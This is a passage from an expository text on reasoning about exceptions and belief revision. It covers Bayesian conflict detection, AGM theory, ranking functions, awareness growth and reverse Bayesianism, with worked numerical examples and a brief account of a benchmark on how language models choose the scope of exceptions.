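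This way, the program doesn't have to search through everything it believes. But the lists contain no reason to blame the element instead of the thermometer, and Cohen calls the choice among equally consistent revisions "highly arbitrary". The method also needs an outright contradiction, which a probability model seldom produces, and it can only identify an exception as the cause if somebody has put it on an out-list.

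### Retracting one finding at a time

A user of a Bayesian network can remove a finding and see whether the conflict disappears. This does not help when there are only two findings, because removing either one leaves a single finding, which always has a conflict of 0. Suppose, though, that the tank has a second, equally accurate thermometer, which reads hot.

| Findings | Conflict (bits) |
|---|---|
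| All three | 8.0 |
| Without the first thermometer | −1.0 |
| Without the second thermometer | 8.0 |
| Without the switch | 8.0 |

Only removing the first thermometer resolves the conflict, so it is the obvious suspect.

The simplest way to get these numbers is to run the whole network again for each set of findings, which is slow when there are many sets. HUGIN's usual updating method makes shortcuts difficult because it overwrites the network's tables. Once a finding has changed an entry to 0, no later calculation can recover the original number. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 1995) describes a method that leaves the original tables unchanged. It separately stores the findings and the messages passed between groups of variables, so the program can combine whichever pieces it needs.

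Jensen's example has nine findings, which form 510 smaller sets. A single run gives easy access to the probabilities of 46 of these, including all nine sets that leave out one finding. The method seldom takes more than twice as long as HUGIN's. It can also substitute one value for another without a new run, so a user can check what would follow if a finding had been different, which would have been useful for the wrong amplitude in MUNIN.

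However, retraction can point to the wrong thing. If the second thermometer also reads cold, the conflict is again 8.0 bits, and now only removing the switch finding brings it down to −1.0. But the switch really is on. The failed assumption is that the switch controls the water temperature, and that assumption is in one of the network's tables, not among its findings.

### An exception variable for each node

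The program can test the tables with the exception variables from Laskey's 1991 paper. When an exception holds, a node no longer depends on its parents. The program updates the odds of an exception by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

Go back to the tank with one thermometer. Suppose that a burnt-out element always leaves the water cold and has a probability of 0.1%. A faulty thermometer reads cold half the time, whatever the temperature, and has a probability of 1%. If neither has failed and the switch is on, the probability of a cold reading is

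0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.002.

The first term covers hot water with a misreading, and the second covers cold water with a correct reading. Each exception's likelihood ratio is its probability of a cold reading divided by 0.002.

| Exception | Probability beforehand | Probability of a cold reading if it holds | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards, ignoring the other exception | Probability afterwards, allowing for both |
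|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt-out element | 0.1% | 0.999 | 500 | 33% | 12% |
| Faulty thermometer | 1% | 0.5 | 250 | 72% | 63% |

A burnt-out element explains the reading better, but a faulty thermometer is more probable because it is ten times as common. A program that ranked the faults by likelihood ratio alone would wrongly put the burnt-out element first.

The two figures, each calculated without considering the other exception, add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for faults that rarely occur together. When a strong alarm has several plausible causes, the program must therefore include them all in one calculation. Laskey notes that exception variables add no loops to the network, which keeps this calculation simpler than it might be.

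Suppose the second thermometer, which has the same fault rate, also reads cold. The probability that the first thermometer is faulty falls from 63% to 2%, and the probability of a burnt-out element rises from 12% to 49%. Most of the remaining probability is that the water is cold for a reason already included in the original 0.1%, such as someone having used up the hot water.

Laskey's 1990 paper gives three signs that an argument in the network is suspect: changing its strength would greatly reduce the conflict, one of its rebuttals has become probable, or information the program is now using would invalidate its warrant or backing. Retracting findings is a rough test for the first sign, and exception variables test for the second. To detect the third, the program must go back to the knowledge behind the argument, as Prescilla did when she remembered the children.

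### Weighing conflict against resistance

Cohen's 1986 design, the Non-Monotonic Probabilist, combines truth maintenance with belief functions, which can give numerical support to a set of hypotheses without dividing it among them. Suppose a certain texture indicates a building 70% of the time in a collection of training photographs. If there is a 30% chance that the collection is irrelevant to the region being studied, the program *discounts* this rule by 30%. Support for a building becomes 0.49 and support for something else becomes 0.21, while the remaining 0.30 is undecided between the two.

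In an example that Cohen adapts from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two analysts try to identify an object that may be a field, a forest or a building. Analyst A has studied photographs and gives 0.99 to a field and 0.01 to a forest. Analyst B has independent reports from human sources and gives 0.99 to a building and 0.01 to a forest. *Dempster's rule*, the standard method for combining belief functions, multiplies the analysts' support for each pair of hypotheses, discards the contradictory pairs, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The only pair left is forest with forest, with support of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling turns this into 1.00, although both analysts thought a forest very unlikely.

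| Discounts for A and B | Field | Forest | Building | Undecided | Share discarded before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.66 | 0.013 | 0.32 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 29% and 30% | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory, replied that a forest is the right answer if both analysts are infallible, since A has ruled out a building and B has ruled out a field. If they are not, the program should discount their reports. Discounts of only 1% and 2% cut the support for a forest from 1.00 to about 0.013. But they also make a field twice as well supported as a building, even though hardly anyone could tell a 1% discount from a 2% one. Discounts of 29% and 30% give a more balanced result. But Shafer's theory requires someone to set the discounts without looking at what the analysts said, so their disagreement cannot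 be a reason for larger ones.

Cohen's program adds that step. It measures the conflict over a conclusion as twice the smaller of the support for it and the support against it. With the small discounts, the support against a field is 0.34, so the conflict is 0.68. The program then looks for a culprit, which is something that the conclusion depends on but that lacks evidence of its own. It scores each candidate on both counts and chooses the one whose lower score is highest. It then finds the culprit's least supported reason. The *resistance* of this reason is the share of its support that the evidence has committed one way or the other. The program makes a revision only if the conflict, raised to a power chosen by the designer, is at least as large as the resistance.

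Suppose the designer has chosen a power of 2, so the conflict counts as 0.68², or 0.46. The culprit is A's rule for recognising fields, and its weakest reason is the assumption that this region resembles the training photographs. If the evidence leaves 70% of the support for that assumption undecided, the resistance is 0.3, which is below 0.46, so the program may revise the assumption. If only 40% is undecided, the resistance is 0.6, which is above 0.46, so the assumption stays. A designer who wanted a more cautious program would choose a higher power.

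Cohen admits that these measures are ad hoc. Without discounts, the conflict measure is 0 because Dempster's rule has by then given all the support to a forest, so it misses the most extreme disagreement in the table. It also rises from 0.68 to 0.82 when the discounts increase from 1% and 2% to 29% and 30%, although the larger discounts make the analysts easier to reconcile. In 1989, Laskey, Cohen and a third colleague proposed a measure that works better here. It is the share that Dempster's rule discards before rescaling, which falls from 0.9999 to 0.97 and then to 0.50 as the discounts increase.

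### Which exceptions to check first

Under Laskey's three rules of thumb, the program should first look for exceptions that are probable, influential or easy to investigate. If it considered only effort, it would search the explicit level first, then the implicit level, then the background level.

That order ignores the effort of checking whether an exception is true once the program has thought of it. Suppose the tank's owner has listed a faulty thermometer, which takes 10 minutes to check, and a burnt-out element, which takes 60. There is also an implicit exception, that someone has used up the hot water, and asking the family about it takes one minute. After the first cold reading, the probabilities are about 63% for the thermometer, 12% for the element and 12% for used-up hot water.

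If only one fault is present and each check is conclusive, the owner can find it fastest by checking the exceptions in order of probability divided by time, highest first. The owner would ask the family first, then test the thermometer, and inspect the element last. This takes 25 minutes on average, compared with 32 if the owner checks the explicit exceptions before asking the family.

Influence can change the order again. If the owner only wants to know whether there is enough hot water for a bath, not how to repair the tank, the burnt-out element and the used-up water lead to the same decision. Of the listed exceptions, only a faulty thermometer would change that decision, so the owner should test the thermometer first.

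### Giving up as little as possible

Belief revision theory addresses a similar question for statements that a reasoner accepts outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains the operations in the theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM). *Contraction* removes a statement and any other beliefs that must go so that the rest do not imply it. *Expansion* adds a statement and removes nothing. To *revise* by a new statement, the reasoner contracts by its negation and then expands by the statement.

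Drew, for instance, held two beliefs about the exam and a rule about grades that together implied an A. Before accepting that the grade was not an A, Drew must stop believing that it was. Under AGM, Drew takes the largest sets of his or her beliefs that do not imply an A, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected sets share.

To decide which sets are best, Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. He thought that laws of nature should generally be more entrenched than single facts because they explain more. By analogy, Drew would give up a belief about this exam before giving up the rule about grades. That seems right for Drew, but the same preference could lead a reasoner to keep finding excuses for a false generalisation. The theory specifies how to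 use an ordering but leaves the choice of ordering largely to the reasoner.

AGM's requirement of *minimal change* leads to its most disputed postulate, Recovery, under which a reasoner who removes a statement and then adds it back should regain all the original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then confirms that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

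The cause is a conditional left over from the original beliefs. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter is also committed to "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter". That conditional does not imply that she had a child, so minimal change keeps it, even though the novel was its only support. Learning that the book is a novel is an undercutting defeater, and a theory that records only what someone believes contains no information about which beliefs the book supported.

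One remedy is a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs that someone holds independently; the rest are derived from them. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives the second from the first and from his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Like Doyle's support lists, but in less detail, a belief base captures which beliefs depend on others.

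Standard AGM revision always accepts the new statement, which is a poor policy when the statement comes from a thermometer that might be faulty. In *semi-revision*, the reasoner accepts a statement that contradicts earlier beliefs only if it has more epistemic value than those beliefs. The tank's owner can therefore reject the cold reading, but still has to judge which belief has more value.

### Revising more than once

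A reasoner has to revise its beliefs repeatedly. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Belief Revision* that an AGM revision depends on a ranking of situations by plausibility but produces only a new set of beliefs, not the new ranking that the next revision will need.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made this criticism in 1988 and proposed *ranking functions* instead. A ranking function gives each possibility a rank, a whole number that measures how strongly the reasoner disbelieves it, with 0 meaning no disbelief. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. The reasoner believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0.

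When new evidence arrives, the reasoner subtracts the same amount from the rank of every possibility that fits it, so that the lowest becomes 0. The reasoner also shifts the ranks of all the possibilities that do not fit by a single amount, so that the lowest equals the *firmness* with which the reasoner accepts the evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that a faulty thermometer always reads cold. The owner accepts the cold reading with firmness 4, then tests the thermometer and accepts with firmness 2 that it works.

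| Possibility | At first | After the cold reading | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, reads hot | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Faulty thermometer, reads cold | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Burnt-out element, reads cold | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both faults, reads cold | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The owner first believes that everything works, then that the thermometer is faulty, and then that the element has burnt out. Each revision produces a complete set of ranks, which the next revision can start from.

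The owner can also undo a revision. If the test turns out to be worthless, accepting with firmness 1 that the thermometer is faulty restores the middle column exactly. *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (1991) defines this property, *reversibility*, to mean that after any revision, some input restores the original state. The paper also defends Spohn's view that a plain ordering of possibilities, without numbers, cannot acceptably account for repeated revision.

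Ranking theory doesn't determine the initial ranks or the firmness of new evidence. Its shifts are also rigid, like those of Jeffrey's rule, so possible undercutters have to be among the possibilities from the start. Small doubts also don't add up, because the rank of "at least one of these has failed" is the lowest of the individual ranks. If twenty assumptions each have a failure rank of 2, the failure of at least one also has rank 2. In the earlier example, by contrast, twenty independent assumptions that each had a 1% chance of failing had an 18% chance of at least one failure.

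### Adopting a revised model

Once the search has produced a candidate, Laskey suggests comparing how probable the data are under the old model and the new one. The comparison is fair if the candidate and its probabilities were fixed before the alarm, but not if someone built the candidate to fit the data that raised the alarm. It is fair for the faulty thermometer, which already had a probability of 1% and a definite effect on the readings.

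Suppose a model expects 5% of a cheap thermometer's readings to be wrong, and an alarm goes off after 4 wrong readings out of 20. Someone proposes a new model in which the error rate is 20%. The new model fits these readings 16 times better:

(0.20 / 0.05)⁴ × (0.80 / 0.95)¹⁶ ≈ 16.

But the 20% came from the same readings. If every value of the new rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the fair comparison averages the fit over all those values. The revised model then fits only 3.6 times better.

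The alarm also introduces bias because it selects unusual data. If the true error rate is 5%, about 1.6% of batches of 20 readings will contain at least 4 errors. Someone who monitors 60 batches should expect about one such batch by chance, and revising the model in response would change a model that was already correct.

New readings do not have this problem. If the next 20 contain one error, as the old model predicts, the 20% model makes that result 6.5 times less likely than the old model does. When new data are hard to get, the reasoner can set aside some of the original data before building the candidate, or require a better fit in proportion to the number of candidates tried, as with Laskey's hindsight models.

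The reasoner can keep both models instead of choosing one. Suppose they initially give a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the thermometer has an unknown error rate. The bad batch raises this to 28%, and the next batch lowers it to 7%. At each stage, they can average the two models' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, as in the mixture formula. This takes more computation than using one model, and the reasoner may eventually want to drop the less probable one. Laskey describes a trade-off between clinging to a failing model, which makes people miss better explanations, and changing models too readily, which leaves them spending all their effort searching and unable to act.

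### How far the exception should reach

After identifying the fault, the reasoner still has to decide which other cases it affects. The owner of the tank could distrust one reading, one thermometer, or every thermometer of the same make. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, study this choice with a set of reasoning tasks for language models. In their example, a theory predicts that birds fly, but a penguin doesn't. An exception for that penguin alone leaves the theory wrong about the next penguin, while an exception for all birds loses correct predictions about sparrows. An exception for all penguins fixes the wrong predictions without changing the correct ones.

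Minimal change favours the wrong answer here. The exception for one penguin withdraws a single prediction, so it disturbs the theory least.

The tasks come from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes and their products do. In some, the model has to supply a missing fact or rule. In the revision tasks, it has to add an exception that withdraws one challenged prediction and preserves all the others. A program checks the answer by working out its consequences, so any exception that meets these conditions is correct. The test panel contains 336 tasks, including 36 revision tasks.

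Simple symbolic repairs solved all 336 tasks. Cooper and colleagues traced this to the data, in which every rule has a single fact about one entity as its condition. A repair can therefore pass by naming the entity in question, like an exception for one penguin. Two of the six language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, also solved every task with both styles of prompt. Of the other four models' 1,054 failures, 652 broke the answer format rules, 366 hit the length limit, and only 36 were valid answers that failed to make the required change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one style of prompt and all 336 with the other. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models choose the scope of an exception.

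The checking program did catch exceptions that were too broad. Cooper and colleagues wrote a deliberately broad exception for each of the 36 revision tasks. All 36 withdrew the challenged prediction, but 34 also removed predictions that should have stayed, and the program rejected those 34. The released test therefore penalises an overly broad exception, such as one for all birds, but accepts one as narrow as a single penguin.

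They are developing a harder version that would penalise both. Each task will include other entities, some of which should share the exception and some of which should not, without labels to show which are which. A correct answer must withdraw the right predictions for the first group and keep those for the second. The designers decide the correct scope in advance, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a single observation could not establish it in the real world.

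More observations can help identify which assumption failed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that penguins as a group cannot fly. If there is no such group exception, each penguin has the usual 10% chance of being flightless, independently of the others. Seeing one flightless penguin raises the probability of a group exception to 34%, a second raises it to 84%, and a third to 98%. A single flying sparrow rules out an exception for all birds. But if the three penguins are the only black-and-white birds the observer has seen, the observations fit an exception for all black-and-white birds equally well. Seeing a magpie fly would rule out that broader exception.

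## Exceptions the reasoner has never represented

A reasoner must think of both an exception for penguins and one for all black-and-white birds before choosing between them. Embedded exceptions are harder to deal with, because Laskey's program would not find one however long it searched. The reasoner has to get the idea from somewhere else, then give it a probability and adjust the other probabilities. Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for starting to consider a possibility that one's earlier beliefs did not represent.

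### Why conditioning cannot add a possibility

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful, and 20% if it is careless. Suppose the inspector thinks the two kinds of kitchen equally likely and takes for granted that the strips work. All five strips turn positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. Conditioning on this result therefore makes a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. But the result was very unlikely either way, and it now occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever she tested.

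Contamination is an undercutting defeater, and she cannot come to suspect it by conditioning. The formula requires the probability that the strips are contaminated and all five turn positive, which her model does not contain. If we assign contamination a probability anyway, it has to be 0, because the probabilities of the two kinds of kitchen already add up to 1. Conditioning multiplies that 0 by a likelihood, which gives 0, so even a hundred more positive strips would not make contamination more probable.

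Another obstacle is that the inspector has already conditioned on the five results, so they have probability 1, and conditioning on them again changes nothing. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this *problem of old evidence* in 1980. Yet scientists count old evidence in favour of new theories, as they did when Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for decades.

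### Reserving probability for "none of these"

The oldest remedy is a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states that none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Abner Shimony proposed one in 1970 but thought nobody should assign it a numerical probability. In 1992, John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, meaning that they take their initial probability from it and the older theories' probabilities don't change.

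Suppose the inspector had reserved a probability of 0.02 for the catch-all, "none of these", and given 0.49 to each kind of kitchen. To update on the five strips, she needs the probability of five positives if neither of her hypotheses is true, which the catch-all doesn't specify. The catch-all's probability rises to 0.99 if that figure is 1, rises to 0.80 if it is 1 in 32, as it would be if each strip were a coin toss, and falls to 0 if it is 0. Laskey's ε also leaves this probability unspecified.

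Earman worried that later theories would get less and less probability. If 0.02 is left at first and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, the tenth starts with 0.02 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.00002. He also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the whole space of possible theories may change.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson question whether a catch-all makes sense from the reasoner's own point of view. To define "everything else", she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which by assumption she lacks. They concede that people have beliefs about things they cannot spell out, so they allow catch-alls but deny that rationality requires them. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that catch-alls are defective. She holds that awareness growth always consists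 in drawing finer distinctions among possibilities that one's beliefs already covered. This may describe an ideal reasoner correctly, but it would not provide the likelihood that the inspector is missing.

### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same:

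P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

This rule adds possibilities and lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. It is the reverse of conditioning, which removes possibilities and proportionally raises the probabilities of the rest.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, explains the rule with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone gives probability 0.4 to tomorrow's being rainy and cold and 0.1 to its being snowy and cold, then realises that it might be misty instead. If they give mist 0.2, they multiply everything else by 0.8, which leaves 0.32 and 0.08, so the ratio is still four to one. Philosophers call this an *expansion*. In a *refinement*, the person realises that an old possibility has several versions, for instance that a cold, cloudy day might or might not be humid. If they gave a cold, cloudy day probability 0.2,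 they now divide that 0.2 between the two versions.

The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 for mist. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out this gap and propose a further assumption to narrow it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, relax the rule so that a discovery can also rule out things the person used to think possible. People often learn ordinary facts while making a discovery, and Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, shows that their resulting beliefs then reflect both. This can make it hard to tell from their behaviour whether they have followed the rule.

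### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine the catch-all with fixed ratios. They give the catch-all a prior τ (tau) and a likelihood for the evidence, but leave both as symbols. Each kind of kitchen then starts with probability (1 − τ) × 0.5. When the inspector compares the two after the tests, the unknown parts cancel:

[(1 − τ) × 0.5 × 0.00032] / [(1 − τ) × 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰] = 3.2 million.

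When she thinks of contamination, she gives it a prior taken from τ, as if she had thought of it before the tests, and calculates how well it predicted the old results. If all three hypotheses had equal priors, contamination is now 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, so the old evidence supports the new hypothesis.

They call this the "vocal" version. In the "silent" version she never mentions the catch-all, treats all her probabilities as conditional on her current list of hypotheses, and gives a new hypothesis whatever probability seems right after the evidence. This is simpler, but the old evidence may then not affect the probability she chooses. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend staying silent until a new hypothesis arrives and being vocal while adding it. They leave open when to start looking for a new hypothesis, though an alarm from a straw model could be the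 signal.

In both versions she learns only how probable the listed hypotheses are relative to one another, not how probable any of them is. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. It matters for an inspector who has to decide whether to close a restaurant, because that decision depends on how probable it is that the kitchen is careless.

Equal priors are also generous to contamination. Suppose one batch of strips in 1,000 is contaminated, whatever kind of kitchen the inspector visits. A contaminated batch tells her nothing about the kitchen, which is still either careful or careless, so there are four cases:

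| | Before the tests | Probability of five positives | After the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips work, careful kitchen | 0.4995 | 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 0 |
| Strips work, careless kitchen | 0.4995 | 0.00032 | 0.14 |
| Contaminated strips, careful kitchen | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Contaminated strips, careless kitchen | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.43 |

The probability of a careless kitchen is 0.57, and the ratio of careless to careful has dropped from 3.2 million to about 1.3. If the inspector had applied reverse Bayesianism to her probabilities after the tests, she would have kept the 3.2 million and stayed practically certain that a careful kitchen was out of the question. The rule gives the right answer if she applies it to her probabilities before the tests, where the ratio was one to one, and then conditions on the results again. (Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem formally, because their hypotheses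 are about how often the strips turn positive and not about the kitchen itself.)

Like the navigation program with ice on its sensor, she can go back to her evidence only if she has kept a record of it in a form that the new possibility does not call into doubt. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that her original evidence, "five dishes are infected", becomes "five dishes appear to be infected" once she doubts the strips.

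Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, raise two objections. First, if τ has no definite value, it is unclear whether it limits how much probability a new hypothesis can take. Second, an ordinary Bayesian's forecasts almost certainly approach the correct ones in the end if the true hypothesis is on their list, and the paper shows that open-minded Bayesians lose this guarantee. They might keep meeting new hypotheses built to fit the results so far, like Laskey's hindsight models, and each would get full credit for fitting those results.

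Their solution is to limit the priors of new hypotheses and to treat each one as if it had predicted the old evidence exactly as well as the reasoner did. The old evidence then neither helps nor harms the new hypothesis. Contamination would start at a probability of 0.001 rather than 0.86, and each further positive strip would multiply its odds against a careless kitchen by 5. After five more positives, its probability would reach 0.76. This protects the inspector against explanations invented to fit the evidence, but she loses a correct inference from the first five strips. In this case she could have both the protection and the inference by dipping a spare strip in clean water.

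### Leaving room in a single rule

A reasoner can also leave room for unknown exceptions in a particular rule, as Laskey's catch-all rebuttal does. Norman (2014), in *Probability Distinguishes Different Types of Conditional Statements*, distinguishes two ways to handle exceptions to an "if–then" statement: revise it when new information arrives, or word it cautiously from the start. The cautious wording adds an anonymous term, so the inspector's rule becomes "a strip turns positive if the dish is infected and negative if it is not, unless something else is going on".

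Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, this term has a specific role in the model, so its likelihood is easier to guess. Suppose she gives "something else" a probability of 0.001 for the whole batch, and assumes that the strips then turn positive half the time, whatever the dish. Five positives have a probability of 1 in 32 if "something else" is true and 0.00016 if it is not. Conditioning on them raises the probability of "something else" to 0.16. The probability of a careless kitchen is now 0.92, whereas without the term it would be almost 1. Although she has not yet thought of contamination, including the term has reduced the ratio of careless to careful from 3.2 million to about 11.

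When she does think of contamination, she adds it as a named cause of "something else" and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If contamination accounts for the whole 0.001, its probability is 0.86, as in the table. The difference between 0.16 and 0.86 comes from having to guess what an unknown fault would do, which was also a difficulty with MUNIN's "other" states. The "something else" term also covers only exceptions to its own rule, so it would not help if the strips worked and the salmonella had come from the inspector's own hands.

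### Counterexamples to fixed ratios

Mahtani describes a pair of cases that look identical to reverse Bayesianism but call for different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too. You hear singing in the shower and give 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other case, you are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, which you believe always has a lion on the tails side. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 each time, sensible answers would be:

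| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

Taken literally, the rule gives the new possibility a probability of 0 in both cases. "The singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" both had probability 0.5, so they must stay equal, which leaves no probability that the singer is the other tenant. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested limiting the rule to pairs of statements whose comparison the discovery does not affect. That version works for the shower, but it also keeps heads as probable as the lion, which gives a fair coin a 0.4 chance of landing heads. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can work, because the probabilities before the discovery were the same in both cases.

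Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would be only mildly surprised to hear another tenant's voice on your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had stayed with Bob and his landlord many times. Something in your mind must account for the difference, and it can also guide your new probabilities. In Laskey's terms, this makes the other tenant a background exception, because you already had the relevant knowledge. Mahtani does not claim that her account covers radically new concepts, which are the clearest cases of embedded exceptions.

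Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The reasoner first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This seems right for Mahtani's two cases. Stonehenge is another way for the coin to land tails, whereas another tenant is one more person who might be singing. The reasoner needs knowledge of coins and flats to work this out, and only then is it clear which ratios to preserve.

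In Steele and Stefánsson's own counterexamples, a discovery changes the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. In one, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. An affair should now seem less probable relative to their just being good friends. In another, Einstein's special theory of relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in claims about the speed of light that they could already state.

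They also give an example of refinement, in which you wonder whether the foreign film at a local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, then realise that its language might be easy or hard. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect the language to be easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. This makes a thriller more probable, although you have not thought of any new films.

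One reply is that the old statements changed their meaning, so the rule never applied to them. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and it would make the rule much less interesting. Another reply is that the ratios stay fixed when awareness grows, and a separate piece of learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that this second step would be spontaneous and unexplained.

The objection is weaker when the reasoner has old evidence to reconsider. Suppose that thrillers and comedies are equally likely, and that easy and hard language would be equally likely if you knew nothing about the owner. Suppose also that 80% of films with easy language and 20% of those with hard language are thrillers. Adding language level as a variable leaves the probability of a thriller at 0.5. What you already knew about the owner then raises the probability of easy language to 0.9, so the probability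 of a thriller rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This second step is ordinary conditioning on a fact that had no bearing on the question until you thought about language. The inspector did the same when she went back to her five strips.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, *awareness rigidity*. It keeps the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true:

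P_new(A | T) = P_old(A),

where T is the statement that things are as the reasoner used to assume. The inspector satisfies this if T is "the strips work", since a careless kitchen is still almost certain given working strips. Laskey reads every stated probability in this way. But in a refinement such as the film example, T covers everything, so the weaker rule forbids any change at all. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it leaves alone.

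### Estimating one's own unawareness

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time as well as the accepted ones did. He inferred that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Critics reply that science now has far more people and better methods for finding alternatives, and that one scientist's failure to think of a theory does not show that a whole community would miss it. Even if Stanford is right, his argument is a reason to take the catch-all seriously but does not establish what probability to give it.

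A reasoner can sometimes use a record of past surprises to estimate the chance of another. The statistician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, found that the chance of meeting a new kind of thing is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a heating engineer has attended 200 breakdowns, and 10 of the causes came up only once, there is about a 5% chance that the next breakdown will have a cause the engineer has never seen. This assumes that future breakdowns will be like past ones and that the engineer recognises a new cause as new. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops a theory in which a person has beliefs about meeting a novel object and may follow reverse Bayesianism after meeting one.

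A discovery is also evidence about how much else a person has missed. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) model people who can reason about their own lack of awareness. In their model, a discovery can increase uncertainty because the person may not know how to interpret the new idea. It can also reduce uncertainty because the person learns something about what they had been missing.

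Knowing the chance of a surprise does not tell a reasoner how to act on it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, add a second number, the value that someone expects a surprise to have. If an action has a probability ξ (xi) of a surprise worth v, and is worth u if all goes as the current model predicts, its value is

ξv + (1 − ξ)u.

One example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. He expected an outcome worth −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but local people bred cobras for the money, many escaped, and the result was worth −5. Suppose he had suspected that the bounty could have an unforeseen side effect, had put the value of that outcome, v, at −5, and had seen no such risk in doing nothing. If ξ is the chance he gave to such a surprise, the bounty would have been worth −1 − 4ξ for a single decision, so he should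 have dropped the idea if ξ was above 25%. He would not have needed to think of cobra breeding, but he would have had to estimate both ξ and v himself.

After the surprise, the governor needs a new model. Halpern and colleagues represent him with a family of probability functions, one of which takes over when something happens that has probability zero under his current model. This gets around the zero that blocked the inspector, much as Rescorla's extra conditional probabilities do. The replacement beliefs are part of the analyst's description of the governor, who need not have them in mind beforehand. To make a program respond this way, a designer would have to write the replacement model in advance, and the exception would then no longer be embedded.

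A record without surprises may also mislead. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as they predict. They have never skipped the ritual, so they have never seen the sun rise without it, which is the one observation that would contradict them. If they estimated their own unawareness from past surprises, they would put it at zero.

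## How well people find exceptions, and what helps them

Most of the methods described so far require people to search what they know for exceptions and then judge how much they have missed. Psychologists have tested people on both tasks since the 1970s. People respond readily to an exception when someone mentions it, but they allow too little for unmentioned ones, and expertise only partly corrects this.

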